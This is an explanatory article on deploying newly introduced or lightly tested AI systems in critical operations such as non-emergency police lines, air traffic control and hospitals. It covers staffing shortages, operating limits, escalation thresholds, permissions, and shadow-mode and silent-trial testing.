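# Handing critical operations to newly deployed or lightly tested AI systems

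## What is being handed over, and how staff shortages hasten it

Emergency call centres, hospitals, air traffic services and utilities have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that people used to do, often because they cannot find enough staff. Much of that work is clerical, and a mistake wastes an hour of someone's time. The rest is part of *critical operations*, meaning work whose failure can injure people, cause large losses or interrupt an essential service. A *handover* gives an AI system authority that people used to hold, either to do a task or to decide something within it. A system is *lightly tested* when an organisation puts it to work with little evidence from the place, cases and conditions in which it will run.

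An organisation can buy and use software without handing over any decisions. For example, a call centre might run a transcription tool alongside its dispatchers while they still make every decision. The handover happens when a caller's place in the queue starts to depend on the tool's output.

### Four degrees of transfer

Organisations can hand authority to an AI system by degrees. At the lowest level, the system advises. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* describes models at the University of Kansas Health System that scan medical records for signs of sepsis, a fast-moving and life-threatening reaction to infection, and flag the patient to staff, who decide what to do. At the next level, the system acts after a person approves. At a health centre in the same city, software listens to the consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician is supposed to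 check closely before approving.

Some systems act without waiting for approval, unless a person stops them. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed until the driver brakes. At the highest degree of automation, the system acts alone. A bank's fraud filter, for instance, declines a card before any employee could have looked at the payment.

If the person does nothing, the note stays a draft under the two lower degrees, but the action goes ahead under the two higher ones. The effect of a staff shortage therefore depends on the degree. Where the system needs approval, a shortage of approvers creates a growing queue. Where people can only veto, a shortage means that no one checks the actions, and no queue forms to make the problem visible. Managers with a backlog of approvals have an obvious reason to switch to a veto.

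An AI system can also have more control in practice than on paper. A clinician who approves forty notes at the end of a shift without reading them has let the software act alone. Even a system that only gives advice takes over some control, because once nurses stop looking for sepsis themselves, whether they catch a case effectively depends on whether the alert sounds.

### New to the site, or short of evidence

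Newness and light testing often arrive together, but they are separate weaknesses. Newness concerns the people and the site. Light testing concerns the evidence.

Suppose researchers have thoroughly tested a sepsis model in fifty hospitals, and another hospital now installs it. The new hospital has different patients and record-keeping habits, so the model is only lightly tested for those conditions. A careful local trial can fix that, but the system will still be new to the staff. The nurses won't yet know which alerts to distrust, and no one on the night shift will have had to keep working after the system went down.

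Suppose a hospital has used its model for three years and the vendor retrains it over a weekend. The screen looks the same and the staff trust the model as much as they did on Friday, but their experience is with the old version. This is arguably worse than adopting an unfamiliar system, since people tend to be careful with a machine they have never seen before.

### How large the shortages are

The usually cited vacancy rate for American 911 centres, an average of about 25% from 2019 to 2022, comes from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *America's 911 Workforce Is in Crisis* (2023), a survey with 774 respondents. That figure may measure turnover as much as unfilled posts, because the academies describe calculating "vacancy or attrition" from the number of people who left each year against the number of authorised posts. The survey's overtime figure is less ambiguous, with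 70.7% of centres using mandatory overtime. Hiring has since become a little easier. Police1 reported on a 2025 survey by Carbyne, which sells emergency-call software, and NENA, a professional association, in which 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier. Burnout had overtaken recruitment as the main worry, and 22% of new trainees failed.

The size of the air traffic controller shortage depends on which staffing target is used. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026 against a target of 12,563, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. Two years earlier it had put the need at 14,633, according to *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* (Cooper, 2026). The gap is roughly 1,600 people under the new target and 3,600 under the old one. The target fell mostly because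 the FAA cut its multiplier for leave, training and other time away from operational duty from 2.14 to 1.87. The controllers' union had no part in the new plan and disputes the model behind it, *Flying* reported. The rise in overtime is harder to dispute. Overtime cost $64 million in 2008 and $259 million in 2025, and the overtime rate roughly tripled, from 2.4% to 7.3%.

The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to KCUR. That figure is the top of a forecast range, so it is better evidence of what hospital managers expect than of how many physicians hospitals lack today.

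Managers in all of these fields link the tools to the shortage quite openly. The chief medical information officer of Saint Luke's Hospital in Kansas City told KCUR that his organisation views AI as a "workforce enabler" because it struggles to retain everyone from physicians to front-desk staff. Among 911 centres, 42% were using, piloting or evaluating AI by December 2026, as Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported from a poll of 740 emergency communications staff. (That figure lumps a centre that has read a brochure together with one that has let software answer the phone, so it measures interest better than it measures handover.)

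The FAA wants to use automated scheduling to help relieve its current shortage of controllers, but it is not asking AI to separate aircraft. The aim is to raise the time a controller spends controlling traffic from about four hours in an eight-hour shift to more than five, which the agency estimates would bring effective staffing up to target. The FAA says in the same plan that it does not yet use any automated tools to optimise schedules, so no one has measured the software's effect on these facilities.

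### The shortage also removes the testers

An organisation that is short of staff lacks the people it needs to hand work over safely. It needs people who know the job to judge the system's output before it goes live, watch it afterwards, and do the work themselves if it fails.

The emergency communications centre in Hartford, Vermont, has six specialists and four vacancies, according to VTDigger's *'Where is your emergency?'* (2026). It must cover the phones around the clock, preferably with more than one person on duty. Keeping two people on duty takes 336 hours of work a week, but six people working forty hours each supply only 240. Overtime has to cover the other 96 hours, or shifts go short. One specialist often works 65 to 70 hours a week, and she once took a call about a traffic accident from the bathroom because no one else was on shift. A centre this short of staff would probably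 struggle to spare anyone for a month to compare an AI system's decisions with the right ones.

In air traffic control, staff shortages already slow the training that would relieve them, even without AI. The FAA names training capacity as the main constraint on growth, and notes that trainees certify later when facilities regularly rely on them to fill working positions. Shortages probably also reduce the time available for testing software. Police1's *Survey finds public safety agencies face readiness gaps* covers a 2026 poll of 915 public safety staff, most of them in command posts, in which 83% named time and scheduling as a barrier to training. Only 22% thought their agency was prepared for a major operational disruption, and the sudden loss of a system that answers the phones would be one.

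Emergency dispatch centres are also losing experienced staff. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch found that the average centre lost four experienced employees in 2022, up from three in 2019, along with knowledge they would have passed on to colleagues. A recruit can fill a vacancy before having the experience to notice that a fluent machine-written summary has left out a crucial detail.

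### The case for moving fast

People who want to deploy AI quickly have a good point that a lightly tested system should be compared with the staff actually available, who are rarely rested experts able to answer right away. The Gazette reported in 2023 that a mother needed 45 minutes during a storm to report that a falling tree had badly hurt her five-year-old son. He was alive when she began to call, but he died. In New York, people trying to report a burning truck got busy signals or voicemail.

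No one can tell from such cases what a quicker answer would have changed, and a storm can overwhelm a fully staffed centre too. The risk of such surges is, if anything, a reason to use software, which can take many calls at once. Ramos, a serving police chief in California, argues for it in *Governing AI in emergency communications* on the grounds that dispatch has barely changed since the 1980s, demand keeps rising, and it is unrealistic to expect the existing model to meet that demand indefinitely.

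Suppose a non-emergency line takes 1,500 calls a day, of which 2% (30) are in fact emergencies. Its overworked staff lose 5% of those, or ten or eleven a week, because callers hang up in the queue or a tired call-taker mishears. An AI system that recognises 98% of them would miss about four a week. On those figures, the line would lose about 27 more emergencies in each month of further testing than it would with the system in use.

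### The case for waiting

Both percentages in that illustration are made up, and a real centre would have to measure both to know them. If the system caught 90% of the emergencies on this line instead of 98%, it would miss three a day, twice as many as the tired staff. A vendor's result from another city would not show which figure applies. A short-staffed service is also not necessarily a bad one. KGUN 9's *Inside Tucson's 911 center* reports that Tucson's centre would like six police and six fire dispatchers on duty but usually has four or five of each, yet life-threatening calls waited 13 seconds on average from January to November 2025.

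An AI system's errors are also less scattered than those of tired staff. A fault recurs on every similar call until somebody notices, which takes longer in a centre without spare staff. Although Ramos is impatient with the present model, he warns that rushed implementation could delay responses and cause preventable harm.

The most important consideration seems to be how hard a handover is to undo. A centre can decide in an afternoon to hand work to software, but once it lets vacant posts lapse because the software is handling the work, it cannot quickly get them back. A 911 operator in Tucson trains for 20 weeks. Los Angeles police expected the 45 call-takers they hired in 2025 to be fully qualified only by October 2026 (LAPD, *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times*, 2025). A new air traffic controller can take more than two years to train, according to the FAA (2026).

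The harm from waiting depends on the service. Scripps News' *FAA chief predicts fewer air traffic control delays this summer* explains that the FAA reduces takeoffs and landings when it has too few controllers. Passengers lose hours, but the aircraft stay safely apart. An emergency line can't limit the number of emergencies in the same way, so the argument for deploying AI quickly is much stronger for 911 than for air traffic control.

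Delay also improves safety only if somebody uses the time to gather evidence. If a centre postpones a system for a year without testing it, callers still wait in queues and the centre learns nothing. On balance, a staff shortage looks like a good reason to start measuring a system's performance early, and to bring in outside people to do it, but a much weaker reason to grant the system authority early. The staff in Carey's poll would begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Automating transcription and translation frees up staff at little risk as long as a person still hears the call. Handling non-emergency calls is less routine than it sounds if emergencies are hidden among the calls on real lines, as they are on the invented one.

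### Handovers that nobody decided on

Unlike in the cases so far, organisations often hand work to AI without anyone deciding to, because staff start using a chatbot on their own. Security researchers call this *shadow AI*, the use of AI tools outside the organisation's controls, usually without bad intent.

In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first empirical study of it in critical infrastructure. The team, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Three researchers coded the first six transcripts together to agree on a scheme, then divided the rest and compared their readings as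 they went.

Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described unofficial AI use as common, and one put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations, summarise documents and help with code. Most use was conversational, with a person reading the output. No interviewee knew of unofficial AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) or of any unofficial use in safety-critical work. In nearly all of this use, then, the AI only gave advice or produced drafts for approval.

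That is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees were executives and managers, and several of them said that staff use AI on personal phones, where they cannot see it. Their accounts are good evidence that the practice is widespread but much weaker evidence that its riskier forms are absent. The people responsible for reviewing AI output do not always check it, either. Asked about review, one interviewee answered, "Do they fully review it? ... they should". Another described colleagues accepting an answer because it came from Copilot or ChatGPT. The organisations reported no catastrophic harm, though staff had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public services, and one organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

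The reasons people gave were mostly about getting work done, such as deadlines, approved tools that arrived late or did less, and planning cycles of four or five years. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not list staff shortages as a separate cause, so a link to understaffing is plausible, but they did not establish it. Staff shortages and AI use do at least occur together among American public safety agencies. In PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 1,975 staff, nearly 60% reported shortages and 23% already used AI in their daily work. Half of the agencies had no AI policy, so it isn't clear what would count as unofficial use there.

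Handovers can also happen unnoticed through software that an organisation has properly approved. Interviewees in the Australian study complained that suppliers switch on AI features in existing products, sometimes mentioning it only in the small print of an update, and "change the model whenever they want". The organisation may then be running a familiar system that has just changed and has not been tested on the organisation's own work, and its managers may not know about the change.

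## Choosing which part of the job the system may do

Organisations that decide to hand work to an AI system have to choose which work. Answering a non-emergency line, for example, involves several tasks in a few minutes. The call-taker finds out what has happened and where, judges how urgent it is, works out which agency should deal with it, gives an answer or writes a report, and decides when to hang up. Software may do some of these tasks well and still fail at an important one.

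A careful organisation starts by listing these tasks. For each one, it asks how the system could fail, how much harm would follow, whether anyone would notice, and whether staff could correct the failure. It can then write *operating limits*, which are the conditions, case types and permissions within which the system may act. It also needs rules for *escalation*, which means the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Police non-emergency lines are a useful example because several North American forces have published parts of their rules.

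### Finding out what the job consists of

Managers may not know what the work consists of. Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* describes how Jeff Hebert, communications coordinator at the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, learned that questions about jail inmates were among the most common calls to his non-emergency line. He had 30 years' experience in emergency call centres, but he found this out only when software began answering the line, because his data had left out calls that led to no dispatch record.

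Arlington County, Virginia, studied its calls before automating most of them. Kane describes in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* how the county sent its non-emergency line to an Amazon speech service for about 30 days. The service asked callers why they were calling, and staff grouped answers that meant the same thing. Dispatch records had already shown 24,097 entries about fire alarms and 19,318 about towed cars in 2022, compared with 839 about cardiac arrests. The alarm and towing calls took up about three hours of every shift. Counts like these show where automation would save time but not where it would be dangerous.

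San Diego's system, a voice agent called Hyper, went live in March 2026 on a line that takes 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, Police1 reported. It asks callers what they need, follows up with more questions, and then gives an answer, texts a link or transfers the call. Many callers want the city police, the courts or the licensing office, and some used to wait 20 minutes to learn that they had the wrong number. The agent can tell them immediately and often connect them to the right office.

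Figueroa (2026) reported in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that the system kept almost 20% of calls away from 911 dispatchers in its first week. Motorola Solutions, which presents the San Diego agent as its own product, claims 71%. The higher figure may come from a later period or include calls that the agent sends to a new team of call-takers working from home. Hebert expected that team to bring the share diverted to nearly half. Neither figure measures how many diverted callers got the right response.

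### How each task can fail

The tasks on such a line differ greatly in what a mistake would cost.

| Task | Possible failure | Who would notice | Whether staff could put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a routine question | Wrong opening hours | The caller, eventually | Yes, on a second call |
| Redirecting a caller | Wrong agency | Whoever picks up | Usually, after some delay |
| Taking a report of a past crime | Missing or wrong detail | Staff who check the recording | Often, unless evidence has gone |
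| Judging whether a call is an emergency | Treating an emergency as routine | Possibly nobody at the centre | Not once the harm has happened |

A failure in Craighead County, Arkansas, shows why it matters who would notice a mistake. Taylor reported in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the county's AI system had told some people calling about car crashes to file a report online. A dispatcher explained that the county sends an officer to any car accident. The system's answer would have been correct for minor crashes in some other places, so a caller who didn't know the local rule would have had no reason to object.

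Dispatchers there pass errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. That works only if somebody notices the error. A colleague at the next desk may overhear a call-taker giving bad advice, but nobody at the centre hears a call that the software handles alone. San Diego records and transcribes its calls, but there is no guarantee that anybody reads the transcripts. CBS Colorado's *Boulder police to roll out AI assistant to handle non-emergency calls* reports that the manager of the dispatch centre in Boulder, Colorado, promised that staff would review every report the software generates. That is a stronger safeguard if staff have time for it, but it would still miss a call that ended with advice and no report.

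### Emergencies on the non-emergency line

An AI system that answers only the non-emergency line can still receive emergencies, because people choose a number before anyone has assessed their problem. Someone with chest pain may call that line to avoid making a fuss, and a neighbour reporting a noisy argument may hear it turn violent during the call. The commander of San Diego's communications centre said in GovTech's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*, "This system doesn't touch 911 at all," which is true of the phone number but doesn't rule out urgent calls. In Boulder's demonstration for CBS Colorado, someone called about a wild animal, the situation became dangerous, and the software transferred the call to a person on the emergency line.

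Calls in a category that seems harmless can also be emergencies. Arlington's first automated response dealt with storm damage. If a caller's words matched the storm category, the system asked whether the call was about a storm, offered to text a link to the reporting page, and then hung up. The steps Kane describes include no question about injuries. They rely on callers to opt out or to follow the instruction to dial 911 in an emergency. Most people who call about a fallen tree want the road cleared, but the mother who spent 45 minutes trying to get help in the 2023 storm was also calling about a fallen tree.

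None of these centres appears to have published the most important figure, the share of emergencies that the software fails to recognise. San Diego reports hold times and diverted calls, Arlington reports uses of its automated responses, and Craighead County reports the fall in its dispatchers' workload. New Orleans comes closest. Its emergency communications district audited every call its AI system handled during a trial and found that "100 percent were processed properly", according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. The district did not say what it counted as proper, and the system deals only with repeat reports of traffic accidents.

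Real figures are lacking, so this *call-line example* reuses the invented line that receives 1,500 calls a day, 30 of them emergencies. The AI system recognises 98% of the emergencies and sends them straight to a dispatcher. It misses the other 0.6 a day, or about 219 a year.

A 98% success rate can still mean many failures over a year of calls. It is also easy to confuse with overall accuracy. A system that labelled all 1,500 calls on this line as routine would be right 98% of the time but miss every emergency. A centre therefore has to ask a supplier how many of the emergencies the system catches and, separately, how many ordinary calls it mistakes for emergencies.

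Some misses do more harm than others. The software might end the call and leave the person without help, or it might put the caller in the ordinary queue, where a dispatcher eventually picks up. The example counts both as misses, but a real centre should count them separately.

### Writing the operating limits

Boulder planned to have AI answer every non-emergency call, in place of its phone menu, after a period of limited hours. Such calls make up about 70% of the centre's volume, Denver7 reported. Its article *Boulder police, fire dispatch center launches AI assistant for non-emergency calls* lists the city's examples of calls the system could handle, including noise complaints, lost property, traffic crashes with no injuries, and "cold" burglaries and assaults, in which the suspect has left.

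Software can take a report of a lost umbrella without first establishing much about it. A crash belongs on the list only if nobody is hurt, and the system learns that from a caller who may be in shock or may not have looked in the other car. The victim of a cold assault may need an ambulance. Boulder says it has safeguards to transfer calls that become emergencies, but some of these calls will have been emergencies from the start. For such categories, the operating limit depends on the software asking the right questions and understanding the answers.

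Norfolk, Virginia, restricts its system more than Boulder does. The system answers questions about police reports, storm shelters and overgrown grass, while any call that needs police or firefighters goes to a live operator, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Operators still handled about a third fewer non-emergency calls soon after the launch. Norfolk's rule saves less time than Boulder hopes to save, because staff must still take reports that lead to a police visit. But a mistake about whether a burglar has left matters less, because a person takes the call either way.

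The limit in New Orleans is narrower still, even though the AI system there answers 911 calls. IBTimes UK reported that it takes a call only when the caller is within 200 metres of a crash already in the dispatch system. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash, and tells them to stay on the line if they were involved or have new information. It handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about one accident.

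Part of that limit depends on a location and an existing record, which the centre can check without interpreting the caller's words. This seems a better model for a cautious start than a general ban on emergency calls. Someone within 200 metres of a crash could still be ringing about a heart attack, and the software would have to recognise that the call was about something else. But the centre can at least describe that dangerous case precisely and test for it.

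### When to pass a call to a person

San Diego's escalation rules name five situations in which Hyper must transfer a caller to a dispatcher immediately. According to 10News' *Artificial Intelligence answering non-emergency sheriff's calls*, they are:

- The situation is an emergency.
- The system does not understand the caller.
- The caller needs a language that it does not support.
- It detects unusual activity or discrepancies.
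- The request falls outside its trained procedures.

Halton Regional Police Service in Ontario uses the same product and publishes almost the same list. The wording probably came from the supplier, which is a reasonable starting point, but each force still has to work out what the words mean locally, as Craighead County did with car crashes.

The rules also have to specify where a transferred call goes. When Hyper recognises an emergency, it can send the caller to the emergency line. Figueroa reported that callers join a queue for a dispatcher if Hyper doesn't know what to do or if they ask for a human. On one day in March 2026, callers in that queue waited 128 seconds on average. That was shorter than the 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier, under the old arrangement, but it is still a long wait for a caller who is hard to understand because they can't breathe.

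A simple way to detect an emergency is to listen for particular words. In Craighead County, callers who say "emergency", "breathing" or "fire" go directly to a dispatcher. Staff can understand and test such a rule easily, but people use the words in other senses and describe emergencies without them. San Diego's previous system mistook "fireworks" for "fire", according to Motorola Solutions, while a caller who says that her husband has turned blue would trigger none of Craighead County's three words. Hyper analyses the caller's whole statement instead, which should catch more of these cases but makes its behaviour harder to predict. A centre could reasonably use both, with a short list of words that always transfer the caller to a dispatcher.

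Software that weighs a whole statement needs an *escalation threshold*, the estimated chance of an emergency above which it transfers the call. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also sends more ordinary calls to staff. The table compares two thresholds for the call-line example, using invented percentages and assuming that every transfer goes straight to a dispatcher.

| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
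|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 98% | 99.5% |
| Emergencies missed in a year | 219 | 55 |
| Ordinary calls transferred needlessly | 5%, or about 74 a day | 20%, or 294 a day |
| All calls that the system keeps | 93% | 78% |

The cautious setting catches about 164 more emergencies a year, but it also needlessly transfers about 220 more ordinary calls a day to staff, or about 490 for each extra emergency caught. At four minutes each, those calls would take nearly 15 hours of staff time a day, or almost two eight-hour shifts. The system would still handle 78% of the calls that staff used to answer, so the centre would still save staff time, though less than it would with the other setting.

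If the centre considers a missed emergency as bad as *k* needless transfers, the system should transfer any call whose chance of being an emergency is above 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 500, the threshold is about 0.2%. On the invented line, a call the software knows nothing about has a 2% chance of being an emergency, ten times that threshold. An unintelligible call should therefore go to a person quickly, and arguably ahead of the ordinary queue. The calculation depends on the software's estimates being accurate. If the software gives a 0.1% chance to calls that turn out to be emergencies 3% of the time, choosing the threshold carefully won't help.

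Salt Lake County has chosen caution, at least in principle. In KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, the director of the county's communications centre said the system would be "very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency, but he gave no number. The centre receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, so each additional 1% that the software transfers needlessly would give staff another 6,000 calls a year.

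Too much sensitivity could also be unsafe. In San Diego and Norfolk, the people who take transferred calls also answer 911, so many false alarms could delay callers who dialled 911 directly. But day to day, centres are under pressure to reduce transfers. Motorola Solutions attributes the 71% in San Diego to repeatedly looking for types of call that the agent was transferring unnecessarily, then adding procedures that let it handle them. This is a reasonable way to cut waste, but a centre that tracks diverted calls every week and never counts missed emergencies won't know whether a change has caused the agent to miss more of them.

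### What the system is able to do

A written rule restrains software only if something enforces it. Many AI systems receive their rules as written instructions, which they usually follow but sometimes misread. A *permission* is a rule that another computer system enforces. If an AI agent's account doesn't have permission to delete records, a mistaken attempt to delete one will fail.

The same list of possible failures can guide the permissions on a call line. Looking up a court's address requires only access to public information. GovTech reported that San Diego's system can also move callers up the queue based on why they called. This pushes other callers back. The ability to end a call is an ordinary permission, but it may be the riskiest. A centre could let the software hang up only after it has answered a question from an approved list and the caller has confirmed that they need nothing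 else. The software would transfer all other calls.

Permissions matter more for AI agents that act on live computer systems, because one request can set off a long series of actions. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury explain that an agent can misread an instruction at the first step and build on the error for dozens more. A wrong decision at step 7 may not show until step 50, so someone who checks the final result may find damage that the agent did much earlier.

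Suppose a dispatch centre asks an agent to remove duplicate incidents from its live database. The agent mistakes two reports from the same street for duplicates, although one is about a fire and the other a fall. If it can delete records, an incident disappears while a crew may still need it. If it can only mark suspected duplicates, a dispatcher sees both reports and corrects the mistake. The centre can reduce the risk further by having the agent work on a copy, limiting how many records it can change at once, and keeping backups that its account cannot access.

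Huo and colleagues advise organisations to sort an agent's decisions by whether a person must review them before the action, afterwards, or not at all, and to prepare a way to reverse failures. Reversibility is a sensible basis for sorting them. Staff can review a draft message or a marked record later, but a deletion or a shutdown needs approval first, because later review does little good if nobody can restore what the agent changed.

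Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply similar reasoning to power grids and other infrastructure. They would require human approval before high-consequence actions such as restoring or reconfiguring a service, and let AI run stable operations under a supervisor who can override it. They accept full automation where a person would be too slow, such as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, but only if the system's design and safeguards assure safety. They argue for this division of work but do not test whether it prevents accidents.

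Two safeguards would suit most critical operations. The European Union's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override. A technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. For instance, a pump might have a mechanical pressure valve that opens regardless of the software's commands.

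Where staff are scarce, tight permissions can create a backlog of approvals, which tempts managers to loosen every restriction at once. It makes more sense to widen access one action at a time, starting with actions that staff can easily reverse. The organisation still has to check that the remaining restrictions hold. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that the developer has tried to make the agent exceed its permissions.

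## Testing before the system has any live authority

A buyer can learn a good deal about a system before anyone depends on it. Testing usually starts with stored cases, then moves to the site's own recent cases, and then to simulated emergencies and breakdowns. It ends with *shadow mode*, where the system runs on live inputs but its outputs affect nothing. Medical researchers also call this a silent trial.

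Testing the system on old files before running it in shadow mode saves time. A fault that takes weeks to show up in shadow mode may appear within an hour on a batch of old files.

### Stored cases

A stored case is one with a known outcome, such as a recorded call that turned out to be about a heart attack. Testers can run thousands of these overnight, repeat the test after every change, and gather rare cases from years of records. They can also give the software and the staff the same test. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, gave six clinicians the details of 50 past heart patients at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, and asked whether each child's stay would be short or long. An AI model was more accurate overall, though on a ward the clinicians would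 also have been able to see the child.

High scores on stored cases can mislead, for example because a large language model may have seen those cases during training. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends fixed test sets more recent than the training data, a statement of any overlap between the two, and the exact model version reported with the results. A buyer can ask a supplier for all three.

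The records may also leave out the cases that matter most. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors diagnose the disease with an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much. Testers therefore know the right answer only for patients whose doctors had already ordered the scan, and the software may do worse on everyone else. San Diego's call records similarly left out calls that led to no dispatch, so a test built on them would include none of the callers whom staff had wrongly turned away.

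Many products reach the market with little published evidence beyond such tests. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers searched for trials of 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, which follow new patients, and only three devices had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. Hospitals may have run other tests without registering or publishing them, but a new buyer can't learn from those.

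### The site's own recent cases

The next test uses cases from the place where the system will work, with its accents, street names, equipment and habits of record-keeping. The cases should be recent and in the exact format the live system will supply. If the organisation adjusts the system to suit the site, *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* advises reporting performance before and after the adjustment and using separate data to make it. Otherwise the test may include cases the system has already learned from.

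Even local records can make the job look easier than it is. Staff correct addresses and fill in blanks after the event, so a finished record often contains facts that nobody had when the decision was due. Testers need to reconstruct what was known at that moment. Records from only a few months will also contain few of the rarest emergencies and perhaps no day when the computers failed.

### Rare and degraded conditions

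Testers can create those conditions artificially. On a call line, staff could call in and whisper, speak over a screaming child, or change their story halfway through. Technicians could disconnect the dispatch database or send as many calls at once as a storm would generate. The system should often respond by passing the call to a person, so testers should check that it does this promptly and that the transfer works.

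Testers can use the operating limits to choose what to simulate, such as a heart attack reported from beside a recorded crash in New Orleans. Boulder's demonstration was one such simulation, in which a call about a wild animal became dangerous. It showed that the software could transfer such a call, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often it would.

Simulation covers only the problems that somebody has imagined. Colleagues who act as callers also tend to know which details matter, and may describe them more clearly than a frightened person would. The success rate in simulation depends on the mix of calls the testers chose, so a centre should not treat it as an estimate of the success rate on live calls.

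### How to run a system in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system receives a copy of each live input and writes its answer to a log that the staff can't see. The staff work as before, and somebody later compares the log with what happened. If a dispatcher saw the system's answer, she might change her decision to match it, and the comparison would make the system look better than it was.

*Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* recommends fixing the model version, decision thresholds and standard for passing before the trial begins, and including every eligible case in sequence so that no one can choose the easy ones. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent running also checks whether inputs arrive reliably, answers come in time, and staff could cope with the number of alerts.

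The comparison should use outcomes as well as staff decisions. In the invented call-line example, there are 900 emergencies in 30 days, and the system recognises 98% of them. Suppose that staff mistake 45 of the emergencies (5%) for routine calls, and that the system catches 44 of those. A centre that treats staff decisions as the right answers will record the 44 as false alarms and the one that both missed as a success. A worse system that had learned to make the same 45 mistakes as the staff would score higher.

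To find out what happened after each call, the centre could look for later 911 calls from the same address and check ambulance and police records. It could also ring back a random sample of people whose calls both the staff and the software judged routine. This takes staff time, but errors made by both are otherwise very hard to find.

The length of the trial should depend on how rare the critical cases are. The invented line receives about 210 emergency calls a week. If one in 200 comes from someone who can't speak freely because an attacker is in the room, a week will include about one such call, and three months about 14. A centre should decide how many critical cases it needs, based on the failure rate it wants to rule out, and run the trial until it has them. It should also allow for seasonal emergencies, such as those caused by ice storms, which a summer trial would miss.

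Shadow mode works better for a system that judges a finished input than for one that holds a conversation. An AI call-taker can listen to a real call and record whether it would have transferred the caller, but the human call-taker is asking the questions. If she asks whether anyone is hurt, the software gets the answer even though it might never have asked. Testing the software's own questioning requires simulated calls, and later real ones with a person listening.

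### What happened in hospital trials

In an early, well-documented example from Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen blocked kidney than to a randomly chosen unblocked one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

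The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. The model's AUROC fell to 0.50. It was useless because it labelled every kidney as blocked, but it would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only the share of blockages it caught, which was 100%.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the difference persisted after the team put the new images through the same processing steps. When they saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys,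 in which the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92. The model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unblocked kidneys.

Joshi and colleagues argue that reviewing differences between the patient populations before the silent trial could have saved time. That is good general advice, but here it would probably have led the team to pursue the same wrong explanation. A trial run on a few dozen recent files, in the format the clinic actually produced, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

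A smaller fall in performance can be harder to interpret. At Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues ran a model silently from January to June 2024 on 1,052 admissions. It predicted whether a child would stay for up to three days or longer, which is useful for planning beds. The team could check every prediction as soon as the child went home. Accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 88% in the earlier test on stored cases.

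The live error rate was about 22%, nearly double the earlier 12%, and the model recognised 82% of long stays instead of 91%. Rigny and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. The live figure may still be good enough for planning beds. A pass mark set in advance would settle whether it is, without relying on how people interpret "consistent".

The largest of these trials took place in seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Greater Manchester, where the software was meant to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue for a radiologist. It can detect 124 findings, and the hospitals had to choose which should give an X-ray priority. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used two sets of X-rays to decide. One came from 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer. The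 other contained 13,802 X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024, which the software read in shadow mode.

| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Share of known cancers prioritised | Share of family doctors' X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 findings, each over five times as common in the cancer group | 90.8% | 10.8% |
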